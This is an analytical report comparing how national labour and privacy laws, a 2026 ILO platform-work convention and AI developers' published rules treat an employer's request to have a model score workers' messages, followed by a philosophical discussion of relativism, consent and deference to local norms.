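Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses should cooperate with government policy but face no penalties if they don't, and the government's AI guidelines for business are voluntary. The binding law is the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, under which an employer must specify why it uses workers' data and inform them. The regulator advises employers that monitor staff to write the purpose into internal rules, put someone in charge and check that the monitoring follows the rules. It also says that consulting the union first is desirable. Courts have tolerated monitoring. In 2001 the Tokyo District Court rejected a claim by an employee whose manager had read her private emails on the company system, holding that monitoring is unlawful only if it goes beyond what society accepts, given its purpose and methods. There is apparently no leading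 judgment on AI scoring of workers, but one dispute has been settled. A union at IBM Japan complained in 2020 that the company would not explain how its Watson AI contributed to pay decisions, and in 2024 IBM agreed to disclose the factors the system used.

South Korea has more binding rules. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, classes AI that makes significant judgments about individuals, such as in hiring, as "high-impact" and requires risk management, explanations and human oversight. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer services built on it, so they may not cover an employer that only uses a tool it bought. Since March 2024 the Personal Information Protection Act has also let people demand an explanation of a fully automated decision and, in some cases, refuse one that significantly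 affects their rights. Firms with at least 30 employees must consult a joint council of workers and managers before installing monitoring equipment, but they do not need its agreement. In 2023 the Supreme Court sided in part with union officials who had covered a truck maker's security cameras with plastic bags, because the firm had filmed people at work without their consent.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is binding and on paper resembles the GDPR. An employer can process workers' data without consent if this is necessary for managing staff under properly adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. It must assess the impact of automated decisions beforehand, and workers can refuse a decision that has a major effect on them if software alone made it. The Labour Contract Law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on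 rules that directly affect workers, but not to get their approval. Separate rules from 2022 require platforms to protect workers' rights when algorithms assign orders or set pay and hours. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts should follow, about the telecoms company ZTE. ZTE had dismissed a salesman whose ratings were in the lowest band, which its system reserved for a tenth of staff. The courts found that coming last in a ranking does not prove incompetence, because someone has to come last in any ranking.

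### The United Kingdom and New South Wales

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, so employers there still need a legal basis for monitoring workers and must show that it is necessary and proportionate. In February 2024 the data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, because it could have used identity cards instead. British law on automated decisions has since moved away from the EU's. Under changes that took effect in February 2026, an employer can generally let software alone make a significant decision about a worker if the employer informs her and lets her contest the decision and have a person intervene. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted. Employees are protected from unfair dismissal only after two years with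 the firm, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027.

The Australian state of New South Wales has regulated workplace monitoring since 2005 under its Workplace Surveillance Act, which covers cameras, location tracking and software that records what someone types or does on a computer. Employers must usually give staff 14 days' written notice of what they will monitor and how, and can monitor computers only under a policy they have told staff about. Employers that follow these steps don't have to prove that the monitoring is necessary. They can monitor staff secretly only with a magistrate's permission, and only to investigate suspected unlawful activity at work.

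Cases over keystroke logs have ended differently in Australia and Germany. In 2023 the Fair Work Commission, Australia's national employment tribunal, upheld an insurer's dismissal of a consultant whose logs showed long periods of little or no typing when she was supposed to be working from home. The German web developer won his case over similar records, but the facts differed, since the Australian employer had already warned the consultant about her work.

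### A treaty for platform workers

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. According to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*, the governments of China, Japan and Germany voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained. The American delegate objected to binding rules for a fast-changing part of the economy.

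The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), also known as Convention No. 193, binds only countries that ratify it. It enters into force twelve months after the second ratification, so it could not bind anyone before June 2027. Countries that ratify it must require platforms to:

- tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them or generate decisions about their work
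- explain in writing, on request, any significant automated decision that harms a worker's access to work or working arrangements
- review, "as appropriate", automated decisions to withhold pay, suspend an account or end someone's engagement
- ensure "appropriate human involvement" in these explanations and reviews.

These phrases leave governments a lot of freedom. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide on any suspension, while the convention lets software decide first and a person get involved later. The convention also doesn't ban the processing of emotional data. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the ILO had also planned a recommendation with detailed guidance but ran out of time to finish it.

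The convention covers online work such as data labelling as well as taxi rides and deliveries. Under it, the law of the country where someone works should "preferably" govern her terms of work, unless national law or an international agreement provides otherwise. But it does not protect an office worker whose employer scores her messages, because her employer is not a platform. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* questions this limit, arguing that the risks may exist elsewhere even if the problem is urgent on platforms.

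### Five requests compared

The table covers ordinary private-sector employees under the law as of 5 December 2026, and gives later dates where a signed law will change the answer. "Conditions" means the employer may go ahead if it meets the conditions named. Discrimination and retaliation are illegal everywhere in the table, and ordinary limits on working time still apply when software sets shifts. The first row describes states with no relevant rules of their own. "Covered firms" are those above the thresholds in California's privacy law.

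| | Automatic scheduling | Keystroke logging | Scoring messages | Inferring emotion from calls | Automatic dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal law only | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed on the firm's own system | Conditions: one party consents to the recording | Allowed |
| Illinois | Conditions: notice if AI sets working conditions | Allowed | Conditions: notice if AI scores affect job decisions | Conditions: consent to recording and to any voiceprint | Conditions: notice if AI is used |
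| New York City | Conditions in retail and fast food: advance notice of shifts | Conditions: written notice | Conditions: written notice | Conditions: written notice | Allowed, but fast-food chains need just cause |
| Colorado | Allowed; from January 2027, notice if it materially affects pay | Allowed | Allowed; from January 2027, notice if scores materially influence decisions on jobs or pay | Allowed; from January 2027, the same notice | Allowed; from January 2027, notice, explanation and human review |
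| California | Allowed; from January 2027, covered firms must give notice if no person is involved | Conditions for covered firms: notice | Conditions for covered firms: notice. From July 2027, human check before discipline | Conditions: consent to recording. Forbidden from January 2027 | Allowed; forbidden from July 2027 |
| EU | Conditions: legal basis and notice | Conditions: strict necessity, rarely met | Conditions: necessity and proportionality; in Germany, agreement of any works council | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions |
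| United Kingdom | Conditions: legal basis and notice | Conditions: necessity and proportionality | Conditions: necessity and proportionality | Unsettled: no specific ban | Conditions: notice, human intervention on request, fair procedure after qualifying service |
| New South Wales | Conditions: consultation on roster changes in many jobs | Conditions: 14 days' notice and a policy | Conditions: 14 days' notice and a policy | Unsettled: no specific ban | Conditions: must not be harsh, unjust or unreasonable, for eligible staff |
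| Japan | Allowed | Conditions: stated purpose | Conditions: stated purpose | Unsettled: no specific rule | Conditions: objectively reasonable grounds |
| South Korea | Conditions: explanation on request if fully automated | Conditions: legal basis, often consent; consultation in larger firms | Conditions: the same | Unsettled: no specific ban | Conditions: just cause in most firms; worker may be able to refuse |
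| China | Conditions: properly adopted workplace rules | Conditions: necessity and properly adopted rules | Conditions: the same, plus an impact assessment | Unsettled: no specific ban | Conditions: grounds listed in law; worker may refuse |

### The American and Japanese staff

The firm that wants to score its employees' messages and warn the lowest-scoring tenth would meet the least resistance in the United States. If its American staff work in Ohio, which has no general law on workplace monitoring, the firm could start immediately without telling them anything beyond what their monitoring policy already covers. The manager could sign the warnings without reading any of the messages. The main risks would be that the model marks some ethnic groups more harshly or gives low scores to people who complain to one another about their pay.

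In Colorado, a warning does not clearly deny anyone a job or reduce her pay, so the new law's duties to explain and review might begin only when the firm dismisses someone because of her scores. In New York, the firm would have to give people written notice of the monitoring when it hires them. In California, the warnings would probably count as disciplinary decisions, and from July 2027 the manager could no longer sign them without reading them. SB 947 allows him to corroborate a score by reading the messages behind it, but he would then have to drop any warning that the messages didn't support.

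In Japan the firm could probably do the scoring if it first told staff the purpose and wrote it into internal rules. Voluntary guidelines would also encourage it to explain the system and consult the union. The law is therefore probably not the main reason so few Japanese managers report having monitoring tools.

In Japan, the warnings would cause more legal trouble than the scoring. Japan's Labour Contracts Act makes disciplinary measures and dismissals void if they lack objectively reasonable grounds. In 1999 the Tokyo District Court ruled for a man whom the video game company Sega had dismissed after his appraisals put him in the lowest tenth of staff. The court reasoned that the appraisals only compared employees with one another and did not show that his work was extremely poor or that he could not improve. It also found that Sega could have done more to train him.

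The firm's fixed quota has the same flaw, and its manager has not even defined what counts as a good message. It would be much safer for the firm to use the scores to find people who need help, or to warn someone only after a supervisor has read her messages and identified a specific problem. In Japan, the firm could probably compile a weekly list of the lowest-scoring tenth legally, but the list would give it very little to rely on in court.

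## What developers' published rules say now

The firm's plan to score its staff's messages would face serious legal obstacles in Germany and almost none in Ohio. AI developers' published rules are almost the same for both places and leave most decisions about overseeing workers to the customer. When developers set firm limits on such oversight, they mostly put them in usage policies, which bind the customer, rather than in the specifications that shape the model's behaviour.

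### Five levels of instruction

OpenAI has published eight versions of its Model Spec since May 2024. The latest, dated 29 October 2026, groups its rules under five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. For an employer, the ranking of instructions matters more than these headings. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the previous one, each principle has one of five levels:

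- **Root:** nothing in a conversation can override these rules.
- **System:** OpenAI can vary these rules by product or by the user's age, but operators and users cannot change them.
- **Developer:** the operator can change these defaults.
- **User:** the user can lift these by explicitly asking.
- **Guideline:** these give way whenever the context makes it clear that they should.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) said it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. Quoted text has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. If an employee writes "please don't use this to assess me" in a work chat and the manager pastes the message into a prompt, the model can consider the request as information but doesn't have to obey it.

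Minimum protections for workers would have to be at the root or system level of OpenAI's rules, because an employer can switch off anything lower. The system level would suit a binding rule for one country, since OpenAI can vary that level and the employer can't. OpenAI already has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 but does not appear to have published any for workers in a particular country.

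Mowshowitz found the ranking essentially the same as before, but one change affects third parties. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from the root level to the user level. The model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow. The manager can give that permission, although the employees bear the effects. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference.

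### Whose law applies

The root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are meant partly to stop the model from violating "applicable laws", a phrase OpenAI does not seem to define. When the first version came out in 2024, Joanne Jang of OpenAI told The Verge she hoped it would help people ask, "if models should follow the law, whose law?" Employers still cannot tell clearly from the current version whose law the model should follow.

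It is also unclear whose conduct counts. The 2024 draft barred the model from promoting, facilitating or engaging in illegal activity. In the draft's example, the model should refuse to give shoplifting tips to a would-be thief but could tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. In February 2025 OpenAI narrowed the rule to illegal activity by the model itself. Mowshowitz discussed the change at the time in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

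Under the narrower rule, scoring staff in Munich is a hard case. The GDPR puts the duties on the employer, so if the model only returns a list of scores, one can argue that the employer alone breaks the law. If the model runs as an agent that collects the messages and sends the warnings, it comes much closer to taking an illegal action itself.

Several laws can also apply at once. If the firm's head office in Hamburg decides how to score staff in Osaka, both the GDPR and Japanese law are relevant. A model that obeyed every law that might apply would apply European restrictions in Ohio, while one that considered only the operator's location would ignore the law where most of the staff work. OpenAI does not choose between these readings.

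OpenAI's Model Spec gives the model a way to handle missing facts. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, describes a new section on context. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask instead of quietly deciding. In OpenAI's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a supplier's bank details have changed. By analogy, a model should ask where the employees work before it ranks them. A manager can easily answer in a chat, but nobody is there to answer when the ranking runs as a scheduled job every Sunday night, so the firm would have to put the employees' locations in the model's standing instructions.

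### People outside the conversation

OpenAI's value of acting with care comes closest to protecting an employee whose messages a manager has pasted into a chat. Under it, the model should consider the people who appear in a task or depend on its results, as well as the user. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new principle on social norms as a default, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules. An operator could probably switch off much of this consideration by instructing the model to return only names and scores.

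The principle on norms could work as a country-specific rule without being written as one. Messaging a worker at midnight breaks a professional norm in Stockholm but may be routine elsewhere, so a model that follows "relevant" norms has to behave differently in the two places. To do so, it needs to establish where the worker is and what people there expect, and OpenAI's defaults leave both to the model's judgement.

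The privacy rules mostly concern revealing information to the wrong people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not disclose this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. By the same reasoning, the model should leave an employee's pregnancy out of a report on her performance. The rules offer less protection when an employer uses the model to score employees' messages, because the employer already has the messages and isn't asking the model to reveal anything.

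OpenAI's red lines, which apply to every use of its models, forbid facilitating mass surveillance. This ban appears in a list with genocide, terrorism and child abuse, so OpenAI probably did not mean it to cover an employer reading the chats of 400 staff. The red lines also forbid using the models to undermine human autonomy. A union could try to argue that constant scoring does so, though the October 2025 text leaves this unclear.

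### What OpenAI allows countries to change

OpenAI makes some promises only for products that it sells directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. One is that localisation (adapting the model to a country) will never override principles above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance".

The exception covers only what a law requires, so a law that merely permits something does not trigger it. German law might oblige OpenAI to restrict a feature in Germany, but the absence of a monitoring law in Ohio gives OpenAI no reason to relax a binding rule there. Public approval is not a reason to relax a binding rule either. Half of Poles approve of software that monitors workers, and under this clause OpenAI could adjust its guidelines for Poland on that basis, but not its higher-level rules.

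The clause does not apply to most employers' tools. OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. The promise therefore covers a manager who pastes messages into his own ChatGPT account, but not the system his firm connects to its workplace chat. Employees may well be worse off under the firm's system than when the manager uses his own account.

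OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) sets out how localisation should work. The company wants its models to respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values", partly because governments want AI adapted to their countries and few can build a leading model themselves. Its first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI was also exploring pilots with other countries.

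The Estonian pilot is an easy test because adapting lessons to a national curriculum creates little conflict with the Model Spec. It will not show what OpenAI would do if a government wanted a model that graded workers more readily.

For its consumer products, OpenAI allows localisation to change language and tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If a law makes it leave something out, each affected response must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The response must also mark anything OpenAI has added. Suppose a manager asked ChatGPT to analyse a German employee's mood, and it declined because the EU bans inferring emotions at work. In the spirit of the policy, ChatGPT should tell the manager that the law was the reason. The employee would not be told, because OpenAI makes this promise to the user.

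### OpenAI's public consultation

In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should behave. Participants read prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and turned disagreements with the participants' rankings into proposed changes to the Spec. Its staff adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others.

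OpenAI used the results of its consultation, "Collective Alignment", in the Spec's revision of 12 September 2025. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the consultation led to several improvements to two sections, on the model's limits and on truth-seeking. The listed changes include clearer wording about when the model should keep its instructions confidential, but none concerns the oversight of workers.

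The sample was also far too small to compare countries. A thousand people divided evenly among 19 countries is about 53 each, with a margin of error above 13 percentage points. Eurobarometer interviewed almost 20 times as many people per country. A consultation like this can show that people object to a rule, but OpenAI would need a much larger one to learn whether Germans and Poles want different rules.

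### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules and more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, contains seven absolute prohibitions, including ones on weapons capable of mass casualties and illegitimate seizures of power, but none concerns ordinary management. For nearly everything else, Claude should weigh the likely benefits of a request against the harm, considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they have consented.

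Anthropic lists privacy, freedom from undue surveillance, and the rule of law among the values Claude should weigh. It also asks Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who are not its principals, and to behave as a highly ethical and effective professional would, which includes not harming third parties on a principal's behalf. These passages apply quite directly to an employee whose messages a manager has pasted in. They give her interests some unspecified weight, so two careful readers could disagree about whether Claude should score her.

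Users get firmer protection. Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal action against them, such as unauthorised data collection or unlawful discrimination, whatever the operator's instructions. The operator may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whether someone is a user depends on their role in the conversation. The staff who wrote to Luna, the Claude-based agent that managed the shop in San Francisco, could therefore arguably claim this protection, but an office worker whose messages reach Claude as a pasted file could not.

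Anthropic's constitution has no equivalent of OpenAI's clause on localisation. Anthropic wants Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could accept, which suggests one broadly acceptable way of behaving rather than a separate one for each country. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-purpose models, so a specialised model might follow other rules.

### Usage policies

Usage policies are more specific about work than either specification. The table shows the rules in the versions named. It also includes Google, whose Gemini model runs the Stockholm café, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

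| | Inferring emotions | Automated decisions about jobs | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Forbidden at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden without human review | No monitoring of private or sensitive information without authorisation |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Forbidden in any setting, except for medical or safety reasons | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure; consumer-facing uses only | No tracking of communications or emotional state without consent |
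| Google, December 2024 | No specific rule | No seriously harmful decisions without human supervision | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| DeepSeek, licence for its R1 model, January 2025 | No rule | No rule | No rule |

OpenAI's rule on emotions closely follows the wording of the EU's ban, including the exception for medical and safety reasons, but applies worldwide. Anthropic's rule is broader because it also applies outside work and education. A call centre in Ohio may legally use software that detects anger in its agents' voices, but building that software on either company's models would break its contract with that company. Neither rule is limited to biometric data, so both could also cover detecting anger in typed messages, which the European Commission's guidelines exclude from the EU ban.

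Rules on automated decisions have spread in a similar way. OpenAI's requirement of human review resembles the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions, and gives workers in Ohio a safeguard that American federal law does not. How well it protects them depends on what counts as review, which the policy does not define. In Europe, by contrast, judges have had to consider whether Uber's reviewers meaningfully reviewed decisions.

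A worker usually can't enforce these policies, because they are terms between the developer and its customer. The developer decides whether to investigate or close an account, and it may never learn about a breach. An employee in Munich can complain to a regulator about her employer, but an employee in Ohio whose boss breaks OpenAI's policy can do little more than report it to OpenAI.

Developers can easily drop such rules, as DeepSeek did. The licence for its December 2024 model, V3, prohibited fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and uses that discriminate against people because of their social behaviour or predicted personality. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict use. DeepSeek does not appear to have published a specification comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. An employer can download R1,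 run it on its own computers and change its behaviour by further training. Only the law and the employer's own policies then limit what the model does to workers.

### The four-country request under each set of rules

The manager's request for weekly scores and warnings specifies neither where the staff work nor what a good message is.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives the clearest answer about how the model should begin. The request is sensitive and unclear, so the model should ask what standard to use, and probably where the employees are. It should also point out any serious problem the manager may have overlooked, such as the fixed quota of warnings. If the manager says he has considered this and still wants the list, the Spec leans towards doing the work unless that would break a root rule. Breaking one seems unlikely in Japan and Ohio, because the scoring itself would probably be legal there.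 In Germany and Poland, whether the model would break one depends on whether the employer's probable breach of the GDPR counts as illegal activity by the model, which the Spec leaves open.

OpenAI's usage policy is firmer, and its rules are the same in all four countries. The firm may not let the model decide on the warnings without human review. A manager who signs 40 warnings without reading any of the messages would violate at least the purpose of that rule. The policy also forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. This could cover a friendliness score, though OpenAI seems to have had social scoring in mind and might not object to an ordinary performance review. If the model, without being told to, rated cheerful messages as better, it would come close to inferring emotions at work, which the policy also forbids.

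Claude's constitution gives no definite answer in any of the four countries. Claude could reasonably score the messages and warn about the quota and possible language bias, offer a summary of each team's workload without names, or decline to produce the list of names. Its choice would depend on details such as whether staff know about the scoring. The constitution gives Claude reasons to care about that but doesn't require it to ask.

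Anthropic's usage policy forbids tracking people's communications without their consent but does not say what counts as consent. Staff in Ohio who signed a monitoring policy when they joined have probably consented in the ordinary sense, but in Germany and Poland the same signature would rarely be valid consent under the GDPR. The same clause may therefore have different effects in different countries if Anthropic applies local law rather than the ordinary meaning. The policy also requires expert review for employment decisions, but this might not cover the firm's internal tool, because Anthropic limits the requirement to consumer-facing uses.

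Google's policy raises the same question about consent, and would also require human supervision of the warnings if they seriously harmed employees' rights. None of DeepSeek's rules would apply to a downloaded copy of its R1 model, which might simply produce the list.

None of these documents appears to mention works councils. A model could follow all of its developer's published rules and still score the German staff without asking whether their works council has agreed.

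## Whether a country's acceptance is a reason for a model to behave differently

OpenAI wants its models to respect local "cultural norms and values", but it does not seem to have explained how much a national majority should count when a manager asks for help overseeing workers. Poles approve of monitoring software far more often than Germans do, but survey figures alone do not justify a developer making its model score Polish workers' messages more readily than German ones. Surveys measure what people think, which does not establish how a foreign company's model should treat them.

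### Disagreement, relativism and tolerance

People use the word "relativism" for three different claims:

- Descriptive relativism holds that people or cultures have deep moral disagreements that they cannot resolve.
- Metaethical relativism holds that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a particular person or culture. The Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science's *Cultural and Moral Relativism* defines both this claim and the descriptive one.
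- Normative relativism holds that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality, as Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines it.

The Eurobarometer results support descriptive relativism at most, and only weakly. *Descriptive relativism* (Wong, 1998) points out that societies can apply the same values differently because they live under different conditions. A Dane and a Pole may both want protection from an unfair boss but disagree about monitoring software. The Dane may see it as a threat if her union already protects her, while the Pole may see it as an improvement if his manager favours his friends.

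A developer can therefore have good reasons to treat two workplaces differently without accepting relativism. The rule "score messages only where the staff's elected representatives have agreed" could be right everywhere, even though it permits scoring in one firm and forbids it in another.

Even if metaethical relativism were true, it would not create a duty to defer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* explains that "people ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral claim. If moral truth varies between societies, this claim may be true in some and false in others.

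Tilley (1994), in *Cultural Relativism and Tolerance*, traces the confusion to the phrase "we can't impose our morality on other cultures". It can mean that we cannot truthfully say our obligations apply to people in other cultures, which follows from relativism. It can also mean that we must not force our rules on them or harm them because of our moral beliefs, which does not follow. Tilley's example is the Crimean Tatars of the seventeenth century, who enslaved Russians and Cossacks. A Tatar could have accepted that Russians had no duty to conduct slave raids and still raided them.

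Rejecting relativism also doesn't commit anyone to interfering. Tilley notes that a person can think a practice is wrong everywhere but choose to interfere only if it causes serious harm and interfering would probably help. A developer could therefore disapprove of message scoring in every country and still let its customers decide whether to use it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Wong has tried to connect relativism with tolerance by adding the principle that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were rational and well informed. On this view, if moral standards differ between societies, we can justify less interference, so we should tolerate more. This argument depends mostly on the added principle, which people can accept or reject whatever they think of relativism. The principle also protects workers.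 Scoring someone's messages interferes with her, so the employer and the developer would owe a justification to the Polish worker who objects.

A developer can also tolerate a practice without helping with it. If a developer declines to grade a firm's staff, the firm can still grade them itself or buy another model. This distinction would matter less if two or three developers supplied nearly every usable model, because a refusal by all of them would then work much like a ban.

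### Reasons to defer

A country's democratically made law is a good reason to defer to it. Legislators answer to voters, and courts can check what they do, whereas German voters did not elect the staff of an AI company in San Francisco. If German law gives works councils a veto over monitoring software, a developer should respect the veto even if it thinks the law is a mistake.

This argument is much weaker when a law merely permits something. Poland's Labour Code lets employers monitor work email under certain conditions, but it doesn't require them to do so or require a supplier to help. The argument hardly applies to opinion polls. The Poles who told an interviewer that they viewed monitoring positively were not voting on a rule, and nobody had first presented them with the case against monitoring.

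Monitored workers also know things that outsiders miss. *Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* (2026), a study of an American police department, followed officers who wore body cameras while members of the public filmed them on phones. The officers found the body cameras intrusive but valued them as protection against outside scrutiny, and came to regard them as legitimate. An outsider who opposed the cameras out of sympathy for the officers could have deprived them of something they wanted. This is a reason to ask the workers concerned rather than infer their views from their nationality.

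Governments have used local conditions as a reason for flexibility in international law. The preamble to the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026* (2026) recognises that the platform economy has developed differently across member states. The convention still sets minimum rules for every country that ratifies it.

A third reason to defer is that a company imposes its own values on other countries when it applies one rule worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this when they forbid customers in Ohio to infer workers' emotions, which the law there allows. But doing whatever employers ask would not avoid the problem, because it would also impose a value worldwide, that employers should decide.

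The Prindle Institute (2026), an American ethics centre, considers the view that employers should generally be free to run their businesses as they see fit. It replies that the freedom to watch employees reduces the employees' own freedom, respect and privacy. The law already limits managers' choice of methods. For example, they may not beat their staff. The worry about imposed values is a good reason for a developer to consult widely before it writes a rule, but not to leave every decision to the customer.

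### Consent at work

Staying in a monitored job is convincing evidence of tacit consent only if leaving is a realistic option. A call-centre agent with rent to pay, in a town where every call centre uses the same monitoring software, has little choice but to stay.

EU privacy law rarely accepts workers' consent for this reason. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, makes an exception only where refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a crew films part of an office, and workers who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere. Few workers have a comparable way to avoid a weekly performance score.

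The ILO's code of practice on workers' personal data goes further. Under its *General principles*, "Workers may not waive their privacy rights". *Collection of personal data* explains that this is because workers depend on their jobs and privacy is fundamental. The code is not binding, according to its *Preface*, but it treats the problem as one that workers have in every country.

Moore (2000), in *Employee Monitoring and Computer Technology*, allows more scope for employees to agree to monitoring. An employee may trade some privacy for a benefit such as time off, but the bargain may have been unfair. Moore therefore asks for two kinds of consent. Thin consent means that the employee knows about the monitoring and takes or keeps the job anyway, and a signature on a staff handbook shows no more than this. Hypothetical thick consent means she would also have agreed if comparable jobs without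 the monitoring had been easy to find.

These objections apply less strongly to polls than to signatures. A Polish worker who tells an interviewer at home that she approves of monitoring has no reason to fear her boss. But her answer is a general opinion that doesn't refer to a particular employer or system, so it isn't consent, and it cannot authorise anyone to monitor her neighbour.

Workers can also enjoy making choices within a system that leaves them little power. Cameron, a management researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, studied ride-hailing drivers and found that some followed the algorithm's nudges while others tried to manipulate it. Both groups came to see themselves as skilful, and both ended up working in the company's interests. Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?* gives the example of drivers who turn down several rides in a row to try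 to push up prices. Cameron calls the result a "good bad job". A driver may be sincere when she says she likes the job, but her answer is little evidence of whether the pay is fair or whether she could challenge the loss of her account.

### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one that people form in response to their circumstances, typically by wanting less when they can't get more. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, credits the political theorist Jon Elster with the objection that such preferences are not autonomous. The philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have criticised them too. Nussbaum argues that a just society has to consider what people are able to do and be, not only whether they are content, because deprived people may resign themselves to bad conditions to avoid constant frustration.

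Some of the approval in Poland and Romania could be adaptive, since algorithmic management is common there and may do workers more harm in that part of the EU. But the Danish figures show that exposure alone doesn't produce approval. A Pole who prefers software to a manager who favours his friends may also have compared the two and chosen the better one, rather than lowered her expectations.

Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, applies the term more narrowly to people who perpetuate or settle for their own oppression and deprivation. She warns that treating these preferences as failures of autonomy encourages outsiders to discount what deprived people say about their own lives. An AI company would do this if it assumed that Danes had considered the matter carefully and Poles had merely given up. Khader instead defines adaptive preferences by their effect on well-being, while allowing that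 cultures differ in what they mean by well-being. A developer would then have to examine whether a system harms Polish workers, but would not need to judge their psychology.

The uncertainty matters less if the model offers safeguards instead of refusing. It could suggest that the firm tell its staff about the scores and let them correct mistakes. This would help workers a good deal if they had stopped expecting anything better, while taking very little from those who sincerely approve of the scoring.

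### Who speaks for a country

A national average is also a poor guide to the views of dissenters and of the foreign workers the survey left out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for relativists, who must explain which group's standards count when a person belongs to several, and whether someone who rejects her own society's standards is necessarily wrong. A union member at a Japanese company's factory in Poland, for example, belongs to at least three groups that may disagree about monitoring.

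A country's government, employers and unions may disagree as well. Human Rights Watch reports that during the ILO's negotiations on platform work, employers' representatives and a few governments wanted more flexible rules, while workers' representatives and most governments wanted stronger ones. Littler, an employment law firm that represents employers, writes in *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the provisions on automated management were "very heavily contested". One complaint was that the ILO should regulate labour and leave technology to others.

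Even a single institution can change its position. A developer that wanted to defer to California on automated dismissal would have received opposite instructions from the state's governor in 2025 and 2026, regardless of what Californians thought.

Knowing what is being decided makes it easier to choose whom to listen to. If the legislature has banned a practice, the ban should count even where employers and most of the public dislike it. If the legislature has only permitted the practice, the people subject to it have the best claim to be heard, preferably through representatives who can refuse. An agreement between parties of very unequal power carries less weight, since the weaker side may have accepted it only out of caution. An agreement with a German works council, which can withhold its consent, is therefore better evidence of acceptance than a policy that every new employee has to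 sign. Widespread use of a tool by employers is the weakest evidence.

### Donaldson and Dunfee's theory

Multinational firms faced this problem long before AI models did. In the 1990s the American business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee proposed an answer, integrative social contracts theory, which combines universal minimum norms with room for local choice. They imagined everyone in the world who does business agreeing on basic terms. These people would have deep moral convictions but also want to join communities with different rules.

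Scholz, Smith and de los Reyes, in *The enduring potential of justified hypernorms*, set out how a manager is supposed to use the theory:

1. Find the local norm, which most members of the community must actually follow.
2. Check that it is authentic, meaning that members have a right to speak against it and a right to leave. Without these rights, people may follow the norm only because somebody forces them to.
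3. Check it against the "hypernorms", which are fundamental principles that apply everywhere.
4. If the norm passes, treat it as legitimate and binding, even on members who disapprove. If it conflicts with a hypernorm, don't follow it.

Donaldson and Dunfee call the area in which communities may set their own norms "moral free space". Scherer (2015) explains in *Can Hypernorms be Justified?* that they think the limits on that space save their theory from relativism.

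The authenticity test is hard to pass in a workplace. Most German managers work at firms with monitoring tools, but employees can follow a practice every day while disapproving of it. If a firm's staff have no union, no works council and few other employers nearby, the firm would struggle to show that its monitoring rules express a community's norm and not just the employer's.

Critics have complained that the theory is too vague about which principles are hypernorms. Donaldson and Dunfee gave no settled list, but suggested looking for principles on which religious, philosophical and cultural beliefs converge. Freeman and Harris (2009) attribute the difficulty to the theory's attempt to keep the certainty of universal principles while letting communities influence what is acceptable. A Danish union and an Ohio call centre would both be convinced that they were complying with a hypernorm as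 vague as "respect workers' dignity".

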